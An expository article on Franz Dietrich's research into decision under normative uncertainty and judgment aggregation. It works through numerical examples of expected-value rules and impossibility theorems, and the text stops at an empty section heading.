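# Franz Dietrich on Normative Uncertainty and Judgment Aggregation

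## Franz Dietrich and the two problems he studies

Franz Dietrich is an economist and philosopher who works on the theory of individual and group decisions. Much of his work concerns two questions. How should someone choose when they know the facts but are unsure what is valuable? And how can a committee, a court or an expert panel combine its members' opinions into one coherent set? His method is mostly mathematical. He states conditions that a good way of choosing or combining opinions should meet, then proves which ways, if any, meet them.

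Franz Dietrich is a research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and works at the Paris School of Economics, according to his profile in the French research archive HAL. He has been affiliated with the Centre d'Economie de la Sorbonne since 2013. He took a doctorate in mathematics at Oxford in 2003, then worked in a philosophy and probability group at Konstanz, taught economics at Maastricht from 2005 to 2008, and held posts at the London School of Economics and the University of East Anglia. In 2010 he and the philosopher Christian List won the prize of the Society for Social Choice and Welfare, whose field is how individual preferences and opinions can yield collective ones.

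List is also his most frequent co-author, to judge by the publications on Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's page *M. Franz Dietrich*. They have written on judgment aggregation (combining individual judgments on connected questions into one set of collective judgments), opinion pooling (combining several people's probabilities into one probability function) and how an agent's reasons explain their choices. With Kai Spiekermann, Dietrich studies deliberation, social norms and jury theorems, which state the conditions under which larger groups are more likely to reach the right answer by voting. His papers with Brian Jabarian concern uncertainty about value. With Philippe Mongin he wrote *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* (2010), on groups that vote on the reasons for a decision and derive the decision from those votes.

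### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about value

*Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian 2021) opens with the case of parents who know every relevant fact about a decision but don't know how much their child's autonomy is worth. Suppose their daughter wants to give up the piano, and they know exactly what will happen if they let her stop or make her continue. They hesitate because one view of a good childhood gives great weight to her own choice and another gives more weight to what she could achieve.

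Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts, such as what an action will lead to, while normative uncertainty is uncertainty about value itself, such as which moral theory is correct. Most real decisions involve both. The Paris School of Economics' summary of the 2018 version of Dietrich and Jabarian's *Decision under Normative Uncertainty* uses the example of a health authority that considers compulsory vaccination. The authority may be unsure whether the vaccine improves the population's welfare, which trials can settle. Trials can't settle whether a gain in welfare justifies overriding the will of people who refuse the vaccine, and the authority may be unsure about that too.

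Dietrich and Jabarian describe such cases using valuations and credences. A valuation assigns every option a number for how good it is according to one standard of value. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, here the agent's belief that a given valuation is correct. The credences in all the valuations the agent considers possible add up to 1. Valuations may differ in principle. For example, a utilitarian valuation counts only total well-being, while a deontological one also counts duties and rights. Valuations may also share the same form but differ in one parameter, such as how heavily they penalise inequality.

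Some made-up numbers can illustrate the parents' problem. The valuation that stresses autonomy gives 10 to letting the girl stop and 5 to making her continue. The valuation that stresses achievement gives 3 to stopping and 6 to continuing. The parents have credence 0.6 in the first valuation and 0.4 in the second. If they average by credence, stopping gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2 and continuing gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4, so they should let her stop. If they guard against the worst case by comparing each option's lowest possible value, stopping gets 3 and continuing gets 5, so they should make her continue. The two methods give different answers from the same credences and valuations, so an agent who has stated all her uncertainty about value still needs a rule for turning it into one overall evaluation, which Dietrich and Jabarian call the "meta-value" of an option.

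The averaging rule also assumes that the numbers do more than rank the options under each valuation, and that a 10 on the scale of autonomy represents as much value as a 10 on the scale of achievement. Dietrich and Jabarian adopt these assumptions and call them "strong and debatable".

Dietrich and Jabarian argue that uncertainty about value needs a new theory because the standard models do not allow "autonomy matters most" to be treated as one more unknown state of the world, next to "it will rain". In Leonard Savage's classic theory, an agent has beliefs about states of the world and, separately, a utility function that measures how good each consequence is. A state that includes the correct standard of value already fixes how good each consequence is. Beliefs about states would then contain the utilities, but the theory requires the two to be separate. This argument is only an objection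 to stretching one family of models. Dietrich and Jabarian take no side on whether value is objective or subjective, discovered or constructed, and assume only that people can be unsure about it.

There is some evidence that people experience normative uncertainty. In Jabarian's doctoral thesis, *Opérationnaliser l'incertitude morale* (2023), which Dietrich co-supervised, a large representative survey in the United States found that respondents have this uncertainty and that its extent varies with what they are evaluating.

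Philosophers including Graham Oddie in 1994, Ted Lockhart in 2000, and later William MacAskill and Toby Ord had already worked on the subject, and the averaging rule was the most popular proposal. Dietrich and Jabarian's contribution concerns options that are also risky, because "maximise expected value" then has at least four different meanings.

### Three consistent experts and an inconsistent panel

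Groups face a different problem, which can arise even if every member is sure of everything. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who judge three propositions about the year 2050. The first, p, is that the atmospheric concentration of greenhouse gases will exceed 650 parts per million of CO2 equivalent. The second, q, is that the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice. The third is that if p is true, then so is q.

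| | p | if p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Panel, by majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert's judgments are consistent. Expert 2 expects the high concentration but rejects the link between it and an ice-free ocean. Expert 3 accepts the link but expects neither the concentration nor the ice-free ocean. The majority judgments in the bottom row contradict each other. By two votes to one, the panel holds that the concentration will exceed the threshold, that the ocean will be ice-free if it does, and that the ocean will not be ice-free.

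Majority voting can produce this inconsistency because three majorities need not have a member in common. Any two majorities in the same group share at least one member, so if two propositions each win a majority, someone accepts both, and if that person is consistent, the propositions cannot contradict each other. In the table, Experts 1 and 2 accept p, Experts 1 and 3 accept the link, and Experts 2 and 3 reject q. No expert belongs to all three majorities, so the group's judgments can be inconsistent even though each expert's are consistent.

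*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009), a review of the field, defines the basic terms for such cases. The agenda is the set of propositions on which the group must judge. Here it consists of the three propositions in the table and their negations. An aggregation rule is a function from the members' judgments to the group's, so it fills in the bottom row of the table for any three rows above it. Majority voting on each proposition is one such rule. Another is to copy Expert 2's row every time, which never produces a contradiction as long as Expert 2's judgments are consistent, but makes Expert 2 a dictator.

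Two conditions on aggregation rules matter most for what follows. Independence requires the group's judgment on a question to depend only on members' judgments on that same question. In the table, the panel's verdict on q may depend only on the entries in the column for q (Yes, No, No), so it would have to stay the same if the experts changed their minds about p and about the link but not about q. Collective rationality requires the group's judgments to be consistent and, in the yes-or-no case, complete, meaning that for each proposition the group accepts either it or its negation. Majority voting satisfies independence but violates collective rationality on this agenda.

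Completeness matters here because a group can always stay consistent by withholding judgment. If the panel accepted only what all three experts accept, it would never contradict itself, but it would have no opinion on any of the three propositions, because the experts disagree about each one. A panel that has to advise a government needs to reach some judgments.

The difficulty remains when the answers are numbers. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, which builds on earlier work by Carl Andreas Claussen and Øistein Røisland, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. All agree that GDP is the product of the other two. The last column below is the product of the first two.

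| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) | Product of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 | 3,090 |

Each expert's figures are consistent with one another, but the panel's are not, whether they are combined by median or by average. Averaging would have worked if GDP were the sum of the two quantities, because the average of several sums equals the sum of the averages. The same is not generally true of products. So whether a rule gives consistent results depends on how the questions are related as well as on the rule. Dietrich and List expect the same problem wherever someone must combine several sources on related questions, including the outputs of several AI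 agents.

### From the courtroom to a general theorem

Lawyers were the first to encounter the problem. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), Kornhauser and Sager examined how a court of several judges performs compared with its individual judges, and List traces the modern debate to their work. In his version of their example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it. The first judge thinks both conditions hold. The second thinks the contract forbade the action but the defendant did not do it. The third thinks the defendant did it but the contract did not forbid it. If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If they vote on each condition and apply the law to the results, both conditions pass two to one and the defendant loses.

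Lewis Kornhauser named this the doctrinal paradox in 1992. In the *California Law Review* in 1993, Kornhauser and Sager objected that courts were letting an unconsidered choice of voting procedure settle cases that they should decide on the merits, though they also argued that neither procedure is always better. In *The Many as One* (2004), they wrote that the paradox can also arise outside courts, in any group of three or more whose decision breaks down into at least two smaller ones. List notes that Roberto Vacca published a similar example much earlier, in 1921.

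For Kornhauser and Sager, the puzzle was that two reasonable procedures give different results. Around 2001, Philip Pettit, Geoffrey Brennan and List read the same table as showing that one procedure, majority voting on everything, leaves the group with contradictory beliefs. On this reading, the problem can arise without legal doctrine or a division of the questions into reasons and conclusions. It does so in the climate panel, where the experts also vote on the link between p and q, and Expert 2 votes against it.

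The new reading also made it possible to ask whether a better rule than majority voting would avoid the problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved the first theorem on this question. They showed that, for agendas like that of the climate panel, no rule can handle every combination of consistent and complete individual judgments, always return consistent and complete group judgments, give all members equal weight, and settle each proposition by the same test applied to the members' judgments on that proposition alone. In much of his work with List, Dietrich explores how far this result extends and which of its conditions a group could reasonably give up.

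### What the two problems have in common

The parents start with two valuations and the panel starts with three sets of judgments, and both must end with one. Dietrich and Jabarian make part of this likeness exact by comparing normative uncertainty with a thought experiment of the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who must rank social arrangements without knowing which member of society he will turn out to be, or what that person will value. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, the observer's utility for an option x is a weighted sum of the utilities of the n individuals:

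U(x) = p₁u₁(x) + p₂u₂(x) + … + pₙuₙ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is the utility of x for person i, and pᵢ is the observer's probability of becoming person i. Replacing persons with valuations and these probabilities with credences gives the average that the parents calculated.

Dietrich and Jabarian point out that the match is imperfect. Harsanyi was mainly interested in the case where all the weights are equal, because an impartial observer should favour nobody, whereas a person unsure about value need not find all moral theories equally credible. Dietrich and Jabarian also dispute Harsanyi's view of what the utilities measure. He derived them from each person's preferences among gambles and took them to measure how well off the person is. Dietrich and Jabarian side with Amartya Sen, who held that such numbers represent only the order of a person's preferences, which many other sets of numbers would represent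 equally well. If Sen is right, Harsanyi's observer is in general averaging something other than value.

The panel has a difficulty that the parents do not. The parents can always get a value for each option by averaging their valuations, and they can express their doubts through the credences and the scales. A panel whose members all count equally has no credences to use, and its answers must satisfy logical or arithmetical constraints that the group can violate even when every member satisfies them.

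## Expected value when the standard of value is itself uncertain

### What a valuation may contain

In the piano example, each valuation was just a list of numbers. A moral theory usually also explains why one option is better than another. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a moral theory by a specification of which properties of the options matter in each context and a ranking of bundles of properties. An option is permissible if its bundle of relevant properties ranks at least as high as that of every available alternative. For utilitarianism, the relevant properties are amounts of total welfare, and larger amounts rank higher.

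Amartya Sen's dinner party example illustrates why a ranking of the options alone may not be enough. A polite guest who is offered a big, a medium and a small slice of cake may take either of the smaller two. If only the medium and small slices are left, the medium one is now the biggest, so the guest must take the small one. No fixed ranking of slices allows for both cases, since it would have to rank the two smaller slices equally and also rank the small one above the medium one. Dietrich and List account for both by treating politeness as a property that a slice has only in relation to the others on offer.

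Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist if the only properties that matter are those an option has in every context. The cake rule is not consequentialist, and neither is a prohibition on killing, which they illustrate with a case adapted from Bernard Williams. A captain is about to kill ten people but will spare nine of them if a passer-by, Jim, kills one. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim should accept. But if it also matters whether the chooser kills someone, and every bundle with this property ranks below every bundle without it, Jim should refuse. The option "the captain kills ten" is then permissible when Jim is choosing but impermissible when the captain is.

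Different theories can also give the same verdicts for different reasons. Ethical egoism can make a different property relevant for each person (Ann's welfare for Ann, Ben's for Ben) or the same property relevant for everyone (the chooser's own welfare). Dietrich and List prove that any theory in their framework whose relevant properties vary with the context has a counterpart that gives the same verdicts with fixed relevant properties, though these may need to refer to the context, as "the chooser's own welfare" does. They also concede that their framework can represent any set of verdicts if it admits properties like "being the medium slice at this particular dinner". How much the framework explains therefore depends on which properties one admits.

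Dietrich and List developed a similar model in 2013 as a theory of how people actually choose. On that theory, a person's preferences come from a ranking of property bundles, and each situation selects the properties by which she compares the options. Describing the same options differently can change her choice by changing which properties are selected. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dietrich and List on reasons* objects that they do not explain what makes a property "selected". Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which cup colour is selected predicts the same choice as one in which taste is selected. If "selected" simply means "is the person's reason", the prediction is no longer arbitrary, but then the model presupposes reasons and cannot explain what they are.

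Dietrich and List (2015) argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that beliefs and preferences are real phenomena, comparable to unobservable entities in physics such as electrons. They also reject the radical view that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes instead. The difference between two models that predict the same choices therefore matters to them, though it would not matter to an economist who sees preferences as mere summaries of behaviour. If they are right, there is a fact about whether the coffee drinker chose for taste or colour, even if her choice does not reveal it.

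Two of Dietrich's other papers also model how a person's attitudes change. His 2018 version of Savage's theorem covers agents who become aware of new possibilities. These agents rescale their old utilities and keep the ratios between their old probabilities. In 2019, Dietrich, Antonios Staras and Robert Sugden formalised John Broome's account of reasoning. They argued that reasoning can lead people to attitudes that their existing ones require, but does not in general remove inconsistencies or fill gaps in their attitudes.

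### Four ways to take the expectation

Moral theories can assign the same value to every outcome and still differ on how to evaluate risk. Suppose an option leads to welfare 4 or welfare 0 with equal probability. Its value is 2 on a theory where only expected welfare matters, but 0 on a theory where only the worst possible result matters. Dietrich and Jabarian designed their model for agents who may be unsure how to evaluate risk as well as outcomes.

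The agent considers finitely many valuations v and has a credence C(v) in each. An option a is a lottery that gives each outcome x a probability a(x). Outcomes may include intentions or the context of choice as well as consequences, so the model also covers valuations that are not consequentialist. A valuation is of von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) type if it values every risky option at the expected value of its outcome:

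v(a) = Σₓ a(x) v(x)

Here v(x) is the value of getting outcome x for certain. A valuation of vNM type is neutral to risk in value, so it assigns a risky option the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. A risk-averse valuation assigns risky options less than this average. Risk in value is different from risk in money. Someone who prefers a million euros to an even chance of two million or nothing may still be neutral to risk in value if they think the second million adds less value than the first.

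The rules below also use value prospects. A value prospect lists the value levels an option may reach, with the probability of each. The value prospect pₐ of an option a covers uncertainty about both the outcome and its value. For example, the probability of value 4 is the sum of the products a(x)C(v) over all pairs of an outcome x and a valuation v for which v(x) = 4. The value prospect pₓ of an outcome x covers only uncertainty about value, because the outcome is fixed.

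"Maximise expected value" can then mean any of the following.

| Rule | Meta-value of option a | What the agent imagines knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Expectationalism | Σᵥ C(v) v(a) | The correct valuation, but not the outcome |
| Ex-Post Expectationalism | Σₓ Σᵥ a(x) C(v) v(x) | Both |
| Ex-Ante Expectationalism | Σᵥ C(v) v(pₐ) | Neither |
| Reverse Expectationalism | Σₓ Σᵥ a(x) C(v) v(pₓ) | The outcome, but not the correct valuation |

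Earlier authors had taken the standard rule for granted. All four rules give the same answer in the piano example because the parents know what will happen and take a plain average.

A valuation v assigns values to options, so v(pₐ) and v(pₓ), which apply it to value prospects, need a definition. For a value prospect p, v(p) is the value that v gives to an option whose outcomes have exactly the values and probabilities in p according to v. Dietrich and Jabarian assume that such an option always exists and that v gives the same value to all such options. In the ex-ante rule, each valuation therefore assigns a value to a prospect that includes the possibility that another valuation is correct. Dietrich and Jabarian intend this because they want the rule to assess the option before any doubt is resolved.

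### The same gamble with two kinds of doubt

Dietrich and Jabarian compare the rules on two abstract options, which the health authority from the vaccination example can illustrate. The authority has credence 1/2 in a valuation that stresses welfare and 1/2 in one that stresses consent. Both valuations are risk-averse and assign a value of only 1 to an even chance of value 4 or value 0, although the average is 2. The value of 1 could come, for instance, from averaging the square roots of the possible values and squaring the result: (½ × 2 + ½ × 0)² = 1.

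Option 1 is a compulsory vaccine with known effects, worth 4 on the welfare valuation and 0 on the consent valuation. Option 2 is a voluntary vaccine with an even chance of working, worth 4 on both valuations if it works and 0 if it does not. Each option has an even chance of being worth 4 or 0, but the uncertainty is about value in option 1 and about facts in option 2.

| Rule | Option 1 (doubt about value) | Option 2 (doubt about facts) |
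|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1 |
| Ex-Post | 2 | 2 |
| Ex-Ante | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | 1 | 2 |

The standard rule averages the values that the valuations assign to each option as a whole. The compulsory vaccine has a value of 4 under one valuation and 0 under the other, for an average of 2. The voluntary vaccine is a gamble under both valuations, and each assigns it a value of 1, so its average is 1. Under this rule, the authority should therefore choose the compulsory vaccine. The rule reflects the valuations' aversion to empirical risk but is neutral to normative risk.

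Under the ex-post rule, the valuations apply only to outcomes, not to gambles, so risk does not lower an option's value. Each option gets ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. This rule is neutral to all risk, even if the agent is certain that risk aversion is correct.

The ex-ante rule applies both valuations to the full prospect, which for either option is 4 or 0 with equal probability. Each valuation assigns this prospect a value of 1, so both options score 1. The rule penalises risk whether it comes from uncertainty about facts or about value.

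With the reverse rule, the authority first imagines knowing the outcome. The outcome of the compulsory vaccine is certain, but its value has an even chance of being 4 or 0, and each valuation assigns that gamble a value of 1. The voluntary vaccine is worth 4 for certain if it works and 0 for certain if it fails, which averages to 2. The authority should choose the voluntary vaccine under this rule, because the rule penalizes only normative risk.

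In the published paper, Dietrich and Jabarian define these rules without defending any of them or the general principle of maximising expected value. In the 2018 version, they conditionally defended the rule that follows the agent's beliefs about risk wherever the risk comes from, as the ex-ante rule does here. They objected that other rules impose an attitude to risk regardless of those beliefs. Jabarian's thesis also contains a chapter defending Ex-Ante Expectationalism and another arguing against the standard rule.

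The argument for the ex-ante rule is strongest when every valuation the agent finds credible is risk-averse. The health authority is then certain that risk in value makes an option worse, yet the standard rule does not penalize the compulsory vaccine. But a defender of the standard rule could reply that the reasons for being risk-averse may not apply to uncertainty about value. For example, if the authority objects to gambling with patients' health, it has no such reason to object to the compulsory vaccine, because the vaccine's effects on patients are known. The published paper also leaves open how a rule should reflect the agent's beliefs about risk if she finds both risk-averse and risk-neutral valuations credible.

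Egalitarians face a similar choice. If a doctor tosses a coin to decide which of two patients gets a kidney, the patients have equal chances beforehand but unequal results afterwards. Egalitarians disagree about which kind of equality matters, and Dietrich and Jabarian suspect that choosing between versions of Expectationalism may be just as hard.

### When the rules agree

The four rules belong to a larger family. Dietrich and Jabarian call a pair of an outcome and a valuation a world, because it leaves no doubt about facts or value. Each rule corresponds to a way of dividing the worlds into groups. The agent imagines learning only which group contains the actual world. The ex-ante rule puts all worlds in one group, and the ex-post rule puts each world in its own. The standard rule groups worlds by valuation, and the reverse rule groups them by outcome. Any other division also gives a rule.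 For example, an agent might imagine learning whether a vaccine is safe but not how well it works. Two outcomes and two valuations make four worlds, which can be divided in 15 ways.

Dietrich and Jabarian prove (Theorem 3) that each option's meta-value is the same under every rule in the family if and only if the agent is certain that value is of vNM type, meaning that she has credence 0 in every valuation not of this type.

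In one direction of the proof, all credible valuations are of vNM type, which means that each values any prospect at its average. Each rule then averages within groups of worlds and averages the results, weighted by probability. This gives the overall average however the worlds are grouped.

For the other direction, suppose the agent has positive credence in a valuation w that is not of vNM type. Then there is an option a for which w(a) differs from the expected value of its outcome according to w. Now take two rules that group worlds in the same way except for those in which w is correct. One rule keeps these worlds together, so they contribute C(w)w(a) to the meta-value. The other separates them, so they contribute C(w) Σₓ a(x)w(x). The two meta-values therefore differ by

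C(w) [w(a) − Σₓ a(x) w(x)]

which is not zero. For the voluntary vaccine and either valuation, the difference is ½ × (1 − 2) = −½.

The theorem concerns the whole family of rules, so the four named rules can still agree on particular options when value is not of vNM type. Suppose the consent valuation were risk-seeking and assigned an even chance of 4 or 0 a value of 3, while the welfare valuation still assigned it 1. The two risk attitudes would cancel out, and all four rules would give both vaccines 2. But a rule that separated only the worlds in which the consent valuation is correct would give the voluntary vaccine ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5.

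Many economic models assume that value is of vNM type, and some philosophers argue that it must be. Dietrich and Jabarian reply that even if those philosophers are right, the agent may not know it, and a theory of normative uncertainty should start from the beliefs people actually have. Few people, if any, are completely certain on this point, so nearly everyone who wants to maximise expected value has to choose between the rules.

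### Harsanyi's observer and the vaccines

The vaccine example also shows that the standard rule can differ from Harsanyi's impartial observer, although their formulas have the same form. Suppose the two valuations describe what is good for two people, and the observer has an even chance of becoming either. If both valuations use the square-root method, each person's preferences among gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the square root of value can serve as that person's vNM utility. The compulsory vaccine gives one person a utility of 2 and the other 0, so the observer's average is 1. The voluntary vaccine gives each person an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, so the average is again 1. The observer is therefore indifferent, while the standard rule assigns a value of 2 to the compulsory vaccine and 1 to the voluntary one.

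In 2010, Simon Grant and colleagues proved a more general version of Harsanyi's theorem, in which the observer transforms each person's utility by an increasing function before taking the average. In this example, squaring the utilities recovers the values and therefore the scores 2 and 1. Dietrich and Jabarian point out that this version still does not cover every case of the standard rule, because it requires each valuation to rank gambles in accordance with the axioms, and a valuation that ranks gambles only by their worst possible outcome violates them.

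John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but argued for guarding against the worst case, so his dispute with Harsanyi also has a counterpart for agents who are unsure about value. Harsanyi's results are also limited to cases where the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as Bradley points out in *Impartial Evaluation Under Ambiguity*. Dietrich and Jabarian's model likewise assumes exact probabilities, for valuations as well as outcomes. They cite Christian Tarsney as a critic of such precision and of some of the ways philosophers measure and compare value.

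### Can value be compared across theories?

The parents' decision about the piano depends on such comparisons. Stopping scored 7.2 and continuing 5.4. If the achievement valuation used units a tenth as large, its values would be 30 and 60 instead of 3 and 6. Stopping would then score 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 and continuing 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 60 = 27. Continuing would now have the higher expected value, even though the parents' credences and each valuation's ranking are the same. To use the standard rule, the parents need to know how a unit on one scale compares with a unit on the other.

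Agents who use the standard rule don't need to know whether the two scales have the same zero. Adding 100 to both of the achievement valuation's numbers adds 40 to each option's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The zero does matter for a rule that penalises normative risk. If the consent valuation's scale started 4 points higher, the compulsory vaccine would be worth 4 on both valuations, and the normative risk would disappear. The ex-ante rule may reflect the agent's beliefs about risk better than the standard rule does, but it requires stronger comparisons between theories.

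Another question is how to measure value within a single theory. Harsanyi's utilities do not help someone who thinks vNM utility and value can differ. In *What is risk aversion* (2017), Bradley and Stefánsson extend Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to show that one can measure utility on a numerical scale without assuming anything about preferences over risk. This helps with one agent's scale, but it does not settle how the scales of rival moral theories compare.

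In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two of the principle's main defenders, limit it to cases where all the theories an agent considers measure an option's choice-worthiness (how worthy of choice it is according to each theory) on comparable scales. In those cases, they argue, the agent should maximise expected choice-worthiness. Dietrich and Jabarian note that comparisons are easier between theories of the same type, such as two egalitarian theories that differ only in how heavily they penalise inequality. Comparing a utilitarian theory with a theory of rights is harder, because they may share no unit.

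Côté (2023) raises the most radical objection in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*. He argues that under reasonable and very minimal definitions of a moral theory, expected choice-worthiness is undefined, and every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results. The expectation is always defined in Dietrich and Jabarian's model, but only because they assume finitely many valuations that assign numbers on a common scale. A moral theory need not supply such numbers. In Dietrich and List's framework, it only has to rank bundles of properties, and it may leave some of them unranked. Defending Dietrich and Jabarian's model against Côté therefore requires explaining how the moral theories people actually hold can yield valuations.

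Other philosophers try to avoid the comparisons. Carr (2020), in *Normative uncertainty without theories*, proposes a decision theory that uses a single description of value, roughly "whatever is in fact valuable", instead of comparing the values that rival theories assign. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, has the agent ask how much she would desire an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory gives it. The parents would ask how much they would want their daughter to stop if autonomy mattered most, and how much if achievement did. Both answers would measure the strength of their own desires, so they would not have to compare the scales of two theories. However, the result would depend on how much the parents care about doing what is right, as well as on what is right according to each theory.

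## Combining judgments on connected questions

### Arrow's theorem for judgments

List and Pettit's 2002 theorem assumed that a group settles every proposition by the same test and gives all its members equal weight. Dietrich and List drop both assumptions in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, which they wrote in 2005 and published in 2007. They keep independence, collective rationality and universal domain, the requirement that the rule handle every combination of consistent and complete individual judgments. They add only unanimity, which requires the group to accept any proposition that all its members accept. If the propositions on the agenda have rich enough logical connections, only a dictatorship satisfies all four conditions.

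Rankings are an example of such an agenda. Someone who ranks three projects in the order x, y, z accepts that x is better than y, that y is better than z and that x is better than z. These judgments are consistent only if they follow the rules for rankings, so anyone who ranks x above y and y above z must also rank x above z. The table uses three rankings that the Marquis de Condorcet made famous in the eighteenth century.

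| | x is better than y | y is better than z | z is better than x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (x, y, z) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben (y, z, x) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cara (z, x, y) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority's judgments go round in a circle, so they are inconsistent.

The agenda must meet two conditions for the theorem to apply. First, a chain of inferences must lead from any proposition to any other. Each step may use other propositions from the agenda as side assumptions, provided they are compatible with the step's starting point and, separately, with the denial of its conclusion. For example, "x is better than y" leads to "x is better than z" if we assume that y is better than z. "x is better than z" then leads to "y is better than z" if we assume that y is better than x, and "y is better than z" leads to "y is better than x" if we assume that z is better than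 x. The chain can go from a proposition to its opposite because the side assumptions change along the way.

Second, the agenda must contain a contradictory set of propositions that becomes consistent if any one is removed, and also if some two are reversed. The three propositions at the top of the table form such a set. Reversing the first two gives the ranking z, y, x.

### Why one member must dictate

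Dietrich and List's proof uses winning coalitions. A coalition wins for a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever the coalition's members accept it and everyone else rejects it. Because of independence, members' views on other propositions don't affect whether a coalition wins. The argument works for any agenda of the right kind, but is easiest to follow with rankings.

A coalition that wins for one proposition wins for all of them. Suppose a coalition wins for "x is better than y", its members rank the projects x, y, z, and everyone else ranks them y, z, x. The group puts x above y, because the coalition does, and y above z, because everyone does, so it must put x above z. Only the coalition's members rank x above z, so the coalition also wins for "x is better than z". Repeating the argument along the chain of inferences extends the result to the whole agenda.

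A winning coalition still wins if it gains members. Suppose the old members rank the projects z, x, y from best to worst, the new members rank them z, y, x, and everyone else ranks them y, z, x. The group ranks z above x because everyone does, and x above y because the old members do and they already form a winning coalition, so it must rank z above y. Only the old and new members rank z above y.

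If two coalitions win, the people who belong to both also form a winning coalition. Suppose these people rank the projects as Ann does, the rest of the first coalition as Cara does, and everyone outside the first coalition as Ben does. Everyone in the first coalition then puts x above y, and everyone in the second puts y above z, so the group must put x above z, even though only the people in both coalitions do.

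It follows that the people who belong to every winning coalition form a winning coalition themselves. There must be at least one such person, because an empty coalition cannot win. If this person accepts a proposition, those who reject it are not a winning coalition, so the group cannot accept its negation. Since the group's judgments must be complete, it accepts the proposition, which makes this person a dictator.

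Arrow's theorem of 1951, the founding result of modern social choice theory, follows when the agenda consists of rankings of three or more options. Independence then means that the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how members rank those two. Dietrich and List derive the theorem only for rankings without ties. They consider the objection that preferences are desires rather than beliefs about what is better. They reply that the mathematics still works if an individual's judgments express what she wants and the group's judgments express what is socially preferred.

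Theorists have since applied the result to things other than groups of people. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) applies it to perspectives on which sentences are true, such as different ways of drawing the line between tall and not tall. If every sentence must be either true or false, and the other conditions hold, a single perspective determines which sentences are true.

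### Which agendas escape

Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman independently proved the same theorem. They also showed that, in a group of three or more, any finite agenda that fails either demand has a non-dictatorial rule that satisfies all four conditions. Their work builds on earlier results by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, who had also assumed that extra support for a proposition never makes the group reject it.

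As Dietrich and List (2013) point out in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, the climate panel's agenda is one of the agendas that escape the impossibility result. In standard logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, and on that reading no chain of inferences leads from q to its negation. The panel could accept p only if all the experts accept it, and accept q and the link "if p then q" unless all the experts reject them. It would then reject p and accept the other two propositions. This rule never produces a contradiction, because the group rejects the link only if every expert does, and then every expert also accepts p and rejects q.

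The rule treats the experts equally, but it is unattractive because it goes against the majority on both p and q and lets a single expert keep the group at its default answers. *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, a 2005 paper that Dietrich and List published in 2010, shows that some bias of this kind is unavoidable. Any rule that treats each proposition and its negation alike and respects complete unanimity is a dictatorship on most of the agendas that theorists use as examples, including the climate panel's.

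### Six conditions for numerical judgments

The GDP panel has the same difficulty with numbers, since its median estimates of productivity and employment imply a different GDP from its median estimate of GDP. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List prove that no aggregation rule for such an agenda satisfies six conditions at once. Three are already familiar: universal domain (which they call universality), collective rationality and independence (issuewise independence). The other three are:

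- **Anonymity:** The result stays the same if members swap their answers.
- **Pairwise neutrality:** If the group divides into two camps, each with its own full set of answers, and one camp's answers win, the other answers would win if the camps exchanged them.
- **Reinforcement monotonicity:** If a member switches to the group's full set of answers, the group's answers do not change.

Theorem 1 applies whenever some answers to three or more questions are jointly inconsistent, but dropping any one of them leaves the rest consistent. This condition holds in most cases where one quantity is a function of several others. It doesn't require chains of inference between all the propositions on the agenda.

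Dietrich and List find independence and reinforcement monotonicity debatable and the other four conditions hard to give up. Averaging violates reinforcement monotonicity. If half the members answer 10 and half answer 20, the average is 15, but it rises if one member switches from 10 to 15. That seems a small fault, and tolerating it can be enough. The panel could use geometric means, multiplying the three experts' figures for each quantity and taking the cube root. This gives about 102.3 thousand euros per worker, 29.4 million workers and a GDP of 3,004 billion, which are consistent apart from rounding, because the geometric mean of products is the product of the geometric means. The method works only because GDP is the product of the other two quantities, and it would fail if the panel also had to estimate a sum, such as total employment in two sectors.

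Independence is the more natural condition to drop. If experts' views on productivity and employment bear on what GDP will be, it is odd for the panel to ignore them when it forecasts GDP.

### Ways round that keep independence

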